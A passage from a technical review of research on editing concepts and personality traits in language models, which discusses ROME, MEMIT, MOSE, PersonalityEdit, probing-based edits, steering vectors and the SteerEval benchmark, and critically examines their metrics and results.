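On LLaMA-2, ROME removes twice as many old members as it adds new ones, so the category looks more damaged than redefined. The damage is fairly local, since answers about the members of unrelated concepts stay the same 92.7% of the time. On Mistral, PROMPT seems to add nearly all the new members, but the model keeps nearly all the old ones too. A model that answered yes to every question would score 0 for removing old members and 100 for adding new ones. Mistral probably included some of the new members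 before any editing, because it included half of them even after a weaker variant of fine-tuning that reached only 36% reliability. Niu and colleagues report no scores for unedited models that would settle this.

Averaging the two scores is fairer because a model gains nothing by always giving the same answer. Across all four models and both kinds of edit, no established method averages more than 51.2%, which is about what random guessing would score. MICE's best average is 57.6%. On LLaMA-2, ROME averages about 30% because the edited model still mostly uses the old definition.

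Niu and colleagues also tried including a few members of the new category in the edit, along with the definition. With MEMIT on LLaMA-2, this improved both membership scores. But editing a concept was meant to avoid editing its members one by one, and this method loses much of that advantage.

Defining a concept and applying it may be separate abilities even without editing. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the two separately in unedited models by asking them to define 32 concepts and then judge whether examples are true instances. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) make 976 edits that change a member's category rather than a concept's definition. They then use multiple-choice questions to check whether the model attributes the new category's properties to the member, as someone who learns that a korat is a cat can infer that it has claws.

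### Superclasses and levels of abstraction

The standard scores are similar whether or not the new definition comes from the same superclass. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, reliability differs by less than one point for every method. Concept Consistency, however, shows that models write the new definition more often when it comes from a related concept. Wang and colleagues suggest that the existing link between the two concepts helps.

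Niu and colleagues report a larger gap on Mistral when they ask which superclass the edited concept belongs to, with average scores of 91.1% for edits within a superclass and 77.7% for edits across superclasses. This is weak evidence that related concepts are easier to edit, because when both concepts have the same superclass, the right answer is the one the model would have given before the edit.

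Wang and colleagues also compared concepts at the bottom of the hierarchy with those in the middle. Some methods did slightly better at the bottom, but the team considered the gap too small to matter. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, seem to disagree, concluding that abstract knowledge is harder to edit. They built 99 chains such as British Shorthair, cat, animal, and edited one link at each level. The specific edit turns a British Shorthair into a kind of dog, and the abstract one turns a cat into a kind of plant. They call a new fact "perplexing" to the degree that the model finds it improbable beforehand, and they measure how poorly an edit worked in the same way afterwards:

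$$
\text{perplexingness} = -\log P_{\text{before}}(o^* \mid s, r), \qquad \text{ineffectiveness} = -\log P_{\text{after}}(o^* \mid s, r)
$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $r$ is the relation "is a kind of" and $o^*$ is the new category. Abstract edits had higher perplexity under all three models tested, GPT2-Large, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Facts with higher perplexity also tended to be harder to edit into the models. On CounterFact, this correlation was significant for all twelve combinations of model and method, though it ranged from 0.06 to 0.64.

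The direct comparison between levels is much less clear. Abstract edits worked significantly worse in only three of the twelve combinations: MEMIT on both GPT-2 models and ROME on GPT2-XL. The test was one-sided and could only detect whether abstract edits worked worse. Five of the other p-values are above 0.95, so a test in the opposite direction would have found that abstract edits worked significantly *better*. Four of those five come from fine-tuning and LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning.

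So the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ge and colleagues also changed only a single category word, while ConceptEdit changes a whole definition. And in the cat example, the abstract edit makes a bigger change (animal to plant) than the specific one (cat to dog), so the size of the change could explain some of the difficulty that Ge and colleagues attribute to abstraction.

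### Tracing a concept through the model

To see where concepts sit inside the 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Wang and colleagues applied the tracing method behind ROME to "publisher". One prompt asked for the category of a member ("Victoria University Press is a type of"), one asked for the definition of "publisher", and one asked whether the member was a type of publisher. The team put noise on the member's name, the concept's name or both, then restored the original activations one at a time. If $P_*$ is the probability of the right answer in the noisy run, the indirect effect of restoring the activation $h_i^l$ at token $i$ and layer $l$ is the probability it recovers:

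$$
\mathrm{IE}(h_i^l) = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^l} - P_*
$$

When the model had to name a member's category, feed-forward modules mattered most early, and attention modules, which pass information between tokens, mattered most later. For the definition, both mattered early. When the prompt contained both names, the strongest effects in attention moved to about the first ten layers. ROME and MEMIT write only into feed-forward modules, and Wang and colleagues suggest this could be why the two methods change definitions more easily than membership.

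The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one model and two concepts, "publisher" and "school", which gave similar patterns. A question that contains two names also has to involve attention, because only attention moves information between tokens. On this model, ROME and MEMIT changed membership far more than fine-tuning did, although fine-tuning also adjusted a feed-forward layer. The team did not try editing the attention modules, which would have been a direct test.

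### Many concept edits in a row

All the results so far come from single edits to a fresh model. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, applied ROME to LLaMA-2 repeatedly and tested all the edits at the end. They also tried a remedy of their own called PRUNE. It builds on the condition number of the edited weight matrix, the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix stretches an input. This ratio climbs as edits accumulate, and a high value means that further changes can disturb stored knowledge more. PRUNE shrinks the largest stretches in the accumulated update. The results, in percent:

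| Edits | ROME: reliability | ROME: locality | ROME: Instance Change | With PRUNE: reliability | With PRUNE: locality | With PRUNE: Instance Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 49.2 | 35.7 | 25.0 | 75.7 | 71.7 | 25.0 |
| 50 | 55.4 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 56.5 | 73.2 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 28.3 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 46.2 | 64.1 | 20.0 |
| 200 | 10.1 | 5.3 | −9.0 | 35.8 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

After 100 edits with plain ROME, the model retains little of the new definitions or the unrelated ones. It also scores zero on a true-or-false inference task where guessing would get about half the answers right, so it has presumably stopped giving usable answers. Ma and colleagues found that ROME held up much better over 100 factual edits. With PRUNE, Instance Change rises from 8% at 50 edits to 32% at 200, while reliability falls. The model drops more members as it loses more of the definitions that were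 supposed to exclude them, which is another reason to doubt that dropping a member shows understanding.

In January 2026, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, reported much better results with a method called MOSE. ROME and MEMIT add an update to the weight matrix $W$. MOSE multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix $R$ instead:

$$
W' = RW, \qquad R^\top R = I
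$$

An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so the condition number stays the same however many edits follow. MOSE uses the $R$ that best produces the new answers while preserving a set of existing ones.

After 4,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, MOSE has a reliability of 97.0% for definitions from the same superclass and 78.6% for those from a different one. AlphaEdit reaches 81.5% and 70.1%, and ROME and MEMIT score zero. MOSE's locality is lower, at 71.0% and 68.6%. The 18-point gap in MOSE's reliability suggests that unrelated definitions are harder to retain over many edits, although single edits show almost no difference.

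Xu and colleagues do not explain what their 4,000 edits were. ConceptEdit has 452 concepts, so they would have had to edit each one about nine times. Repeating the same edit would make it easier to retain, while giving a concept several definitions in turn would make the earlier ones obsolete. They also leave out Instance Change, so their results don't show whether any member changed category.

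## Can the personality a model shows be edited?

Editing a model's personality means changing the manner of its answers, whereas a concept edit targets a written definition. In PersonalityEdit, each edit specifies one topic and one trait. For example, when Mao and colleagues ask a model for its opinion of Coldplay, its replies are vague or contradict each other, and one says that it likes the band's music but not its songs. After an edit towards neuroticism, the model should write something like "Sometimes the popularity and hype around Coldplay make me feel a little overwhelmed", while its opinions on all other topics should stay the same. An ordinary persona prompt instead gives the model one personality on every topic.

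### Three traits and 18,000 opinions

The traits come from the Big Five, a standard psychological model of personality with five dimensions: neuroticism, extraversion, agreeableness, openness to experience and conscientiousness. Mao and colleagues wanted traits that show clearly in a short opinion and that a scorer can tell apart. They kept neuroticism and extraversion because psychologists best understand how these two work, and chose agreeableness from the other three because they found it the most distinctive in opinions. Each opinion in the dataset represents only one trait, although people's remarks usually reflect several. In *Editing Personality for LLMs*, a summary for general readers, Mao (2024) describes this as a simplification that makes the edits easier to evaluate.

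The team had GPT-4 write the opinions on 2,000 popular topics, since language models write better about well-known subjects. Each prompt asked it to answer as someone with one facet of a trait, such as anxiety or depression for neuroticism. The team used facets to keep the traits from being reduced to positive and negative feeling, which an earlier dataset, ConvSent, already covered. On the French city of Arras, GPT-4 wrote that the history and culture were worth a visit when answering as an extravert, and that "sometimes even beautiful places don't manage to bring happiness" when answering as someone depressed.

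The dataset has 18,000 opinions, nine per topic, with 1,800 reserved for testing. People checked GPT-4's opinions on the first 200 topics, and the team used the better ones to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model. The classifier then filtered the rest of GPT-4's output.

### Scoring a manner of speaking

Two of the five measures, edit success and drawdown, depend on the probabilities that the edited model assigns to GPT-4's opinions. Edit success measures the effect on the edited topic, and drawdown measures the unwanted effect on other topics.

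The other three measures judge what the model writes by itself. Accuracy is the share of its answers in which the classifier finds the target trait. The Target Personality Edit Index (TPEI) and the Personality Adjective Evaluation (PAE) compare answers from before and after the edit:

$$
\text{TPEI} = -\big(\mathrm{cross}(p'_e, p_e) - \mathrm{cross}(p'_b, p_e)\big), \qquad \text{PAE} = \mathrm{pae}(y'_e, p_e) - \mathrm{pae}(y'_b, p_e)
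$$

Here $p_e$ is the target trait, $y'_e$ and $y'_b$ are the answers of the edited and the base model, and $p'_e$ and $p'_b$ are the classifier's predictions for those answers. "Cross" is the cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier confidently predicts the target trait. "Pae" is GPT-4's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well an answer fits a list of adjectives such as "nervous" and "irritable". Both measures are positive when the edit moved the answer towards the target. Two ratings can differ by at most 4, but the published PAE scores go up to 77, so the team presumably multiplied them by 100.

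| Model | Method | Edit success | Drawdown | Accuracy (%) | TPEI | PAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | MEND | 55.5 | 1.1 | 35.5 | 0.51 | 7.8 |
| GPT-J | SERAC | 64.1 | 0.4 | – | – | – |
| GPT-J | PROMPT | 38.4 | 12.2 | 34.5 | 2.79 | −6.8 |
| GPT-J | IKE | 47.4 | 2.7 | 39.3 | 3.08 | 27.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MEND | 48.6 | 0.8 | 29.8 | 0.21 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | SERAC | 51.7 | 0.2 | – | – | – |
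| Llama-2-7B-chat | PROMPT | 35.3 | 23.8 | 68.5 | 2.72 | 70.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | IKE | 45.8 | 14.1 | 72.0 | 3.15 | 77.5 |

On Llama-2-7B-chat, MEND beats IKE on both likelihood measures. But the classifier finds the target trait in only 29.8% of MEND's answers, even after the team removed the incoherent ones. If the targets are spread evenly over the three traits, a model unaffected by the edits would score about 33%. IKE reaches 72.0% but has a much larger drawdown, presumably because its examples are still in the input when the model is asked about other topics.

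SERAC has the best edit success and the lowest drawdown on both models. It has no other scores because it could not produce fluent text. The small model that takes over in SERAC had trouble completing sentences. Mao and colleagues concluded that the likelihood measures "may not be entirely reliable" for opinions, which seems to understate the problem.

TPEI has problems too. PROMPT gets a slightly higher TPEI on GPT-J than on Llama-2-7B-chat, although on GPT-J its accuracy is half as high and its PAE is negative. By both accuracy and PAE, PROMPT and IKE work far better on the chat model, which was trained to follow instructions.

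Mao also reported that edits become less effective as models grow, and suggested that larger models may retain their original personality more strongly. The paper's table supports this only in part. PROMPT's accuracy falls from 68.5% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to 60.5% on the 70-billion-parameter version, while IKE's barely changes (72.0% to 71.5%). IKE's PAE does fall, from 77.5 to 65.0.

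With IKE on Llama-2-7B-chat, edits towards agreeableness succeeded most often and edits towards extraversion least often. Unedited models mostly came across as extraverted or neurotic and rarely as agreeable, so the success with agreeableness is unlikely to come from answers that would have been agreeable anyway.

### Is it personality?

The same classifier filtered the dataset and scored the edited models. If it learned to recognize how GPT-4 writes when imitating an anxious person, it would keep opinions written that way and later give higher scores to edited models that copy the style. IKE could easily benefit from this, because it puts examples from the dataset into the prompt. PAE doesn't depend on the classifier, but its ratings come from GPT-4, which wrote the data. People checked some of the training data, but none of the five measures uses human judgments of the edited models' answers.

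The classifier may also respond partly to sentiment. In the Arras example, a reader could tell the two opinions apart just by whether the speaker liked the place. The use of facets makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Testing the classifier on cheerful neurotic opinions and gloomy extraverted ones would help to settle the question.

A deeper objection is that the task may not be editing personality. Mao and colleagues describe traits as characteristic patterns, and a pattern has to show up in more than one place. Their ideal edited model is anxious about Coldplay and unchanged on the other 1,999 topics, which most people would call an attitude to Coldplay if they saw it in a person.

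The researchers argue that because psychologists have found personality in people's opinions, it is reasonable to look for it in a model's opinions too. They also present the narrow scope as an advantage, since it allows finer customization than a persona prompt. Both points are fair, but one anxious answer is still not evidence of a neurotic disposition. It is safer to read PersonalityEdit as a test of topic-specific style.

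### Self-descriptions and internal boundaries

In *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues present PALETTE, a method that edits how a model responds to statements about itself. They base these statements on psychological constructs, and they chose editing because they consider prompts too fragile and think fine-tuning needs too much data. Editing self-descriptions gets closer to a general disposition than editing an opinion of one band. But a model could learn to call itself outgoing without sounding outgoing on other topics, a risk like the one ConceptEdit exposed with definitions and members.

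Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, looked for the traits inside the model. They took topics from PersonalityEdit and told the model to answer with one of the three traits. Just before it began its answer, they recorded its internal representation at every layer. For each layer, they then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recover the trait, and measured how much the representation reduced the probe's uncertainty:

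$$
\text{information at layer } \ell = H(\text{trait}) - H(\text{trait} \mid R_\ell)
$$

Here $R_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$, and $H$ is the probe's uncertainty about the trait, first without the representation and then with it. With three equally common traits, the maximum is about 1.10 if the logarithms are natural, which fits the published values. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averages 0.42 in its first four layers and 1.04 in layers 8 to 11, and is at the maximum from layer 12 on. The other ten models show a similar pattern.

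Ju and colleagues take this as evidence that the middle and upper layers encode personality. But the three instructions differ only in the name of the trait, so a probe could succeed by detecting which trait name was in the prompt.

Their editing experiment is better evidence, because it changes what the model writes. A probe's decision boundary divides the representations that it assigns to a trait from the rest. Each time the model generates a token, the method checks every layer, and if the probe there does not already predict the target trait, it shifts the representation:

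$$
\Delta_\ell = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(\hat{p}) - b - w^\top R_\ell}{\|w\|} \cdot \frac{w}{\|w\|}
$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weight vector and bias for the target trait, $\hat{p}$ is the probability the probe should assign to that trait, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the logit function. The formula gives the smallest shift that reaches $\hat{p}$.

Ju and colleagues made the test hard by prompting for one trait while editing for another. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, their method produced the target trait in 44.3% of cases on average, compared with 32.7% for IKE and 30.3% for MEND. The averages overstate how well the older methods worked. On Llama-2-7B-chat, MEND scored 97% and 94% when the target was extraversion and zero for every other target, for an average of 31.8%. It seems to have produced extraverted answers regardless of the edit.

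The new method is also weak at turning neurotic answers agreeable. On the Llama-3.1 base model, it succeeded only 3.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for turning agreeable answers neurotic, and IKE did better at the harder task on all three models tested. Ju and colleagues point out that neuroticism and agreeableness lie far apart in the middle layers, with extraversion between them, but that distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the difference.

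Their sample answers about Murano, the Venetian island of glassmakers, suggest another reason. When told to be neurotic, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fills its answer with stage directions for nervous laughter and lip-biting. After the edit towards agreeableness, it praises the island's peaceful atmosphere, but its answer still opens with a nervous smile and stammering, so a classifier could easily still label it neurotic.

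Training the probes took 0.1 hours, against 48.5 for MEND, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than two points. Generating an answer took about three times as long as without the edit. Nothing in the method confines the shift to one topic, which PersonalityEdit's task required and which made it an edit in the usual sense, and Ju and colleagues did not test whether answers on other topics stayed the same.

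### ZJUNLP turns to steering

ZJUNLP has moved in the same direction. In *EasyEdit2*, Xu and colleagues turn from permanent edits to steering. A common way to steer is to compare the model's activations on an example that shows the wanted behaviour with those on an example that shows the opposite:

$$
v = h_{\text{pos}} - h_{\text{neg}}, \qquad \hat{h} = h + \lambda v
$$

The difference $v$ is the steering vector. The user multiplies it by $\lambda$, which sets the strength, and adds the result to the activation $h$ at a chosen layer. They can also combine several vectors. Setting $\lambda$ to zero restores the original model. Stronger steering doesn't always give a better result, and steering too strongly damages the text.

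In the team's experiments on Gemma-2-9B, a vector of this kind raised the share of positive answers to neutral prompts from 59.4% to 72.8%, while an automatically written prompt reached 67.0%. For personality, the team gave only an example, in which the steered model is asked whether it is conscious and replies that it is alive and has feelings. The change is striking, but the reply is a claim about the model's nature and has little to do with the Big Five.

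A companion method did less well on personality. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, to remove the irrelevant parts of a steering vector. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, this raised the average success rate on two safety tests from 83.9% to 97.6%. They also claim success with personality in their conclusion, but their limitations section reports "limited effectiveness" on personality and leaves the cause open. Their "personality" tests concern power-seeking and a preference for short-term rewards, so the meaning of the word changes again here.

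### SteerEval: from a broad trait to an exact word

In March 2026, the group returned to personality in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that covers personality, sentiment and features of language at three levels of specificity. One personality target is autonomy as opposed to dependency. At the first level, the model only has to express autonomy; at the second, it has to do so by presenting decisions as its own; and at the third, it has to use the word "self-authored".

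Each domain has eight targets per level, and each target has 105 samples, which makes 7,560 samples in all. Each sample is a question with two answers, worded as similarly as possible, only one of which fits the target. A language model generated the samples, and human annotators reviewed them. The team also rewrote the questions so that their phrasing would not hint at the target.

GPT-4.1-mini rates each steered answer from 0 to 4 on how well it expresses the target ($C$), how well it follows the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

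$$
\text{HM} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}
$$

A low rating on any one of them pulls this mean down sharply, so a fluent answer that ignores the target scores badly. These are the results for personality on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Broad target | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 |
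| PCA | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| DiffMean | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

The last three methods use vectors. PCA and DiffMean calculate them from statistics of the model's activations, and RePS trains them on the paired answers. For broad targets, DiffMean equals the best prompt overall. It expresses the target more strongly (3.16 against 2.71) but follows instructions less well. RePS has the best score at the second level, contrary to the paper's general statement that vectors fall well behind prompts from that level on, which holds better for the other two domains. On Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the best prompt beats every vector at all three levels of personality, though only modestly at the first two.

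Most of the vectors fail when the target is exact wording. DiffMean scores 0.05, no better than the unsteered model, and its answers are about as fluent and follow instructions about as well as the unsteered model's. Xu and colleagues chose each vector's strength by testing several values on separate samples. For seven of the eight exact-wording targets, they chose a strength of 1 for DiffMean, the lowest in their published settings, so stronger steering evidently did not help. RePS does much better on Gemma, but it drops to 0.71 on Qwen and 0.86 on Llama.

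This failure matters less for personality than it seems, because a prompt can name the word "self-authored", and a model that includes it on request shows obedience more than autonomy. The first two levels are closer to what people mean by personality. But like PersonalityEdit, SteerEval scores single answers to single questions, so it can't show whether a model that sounds independent in one reply would still sound that way later in a conversation.
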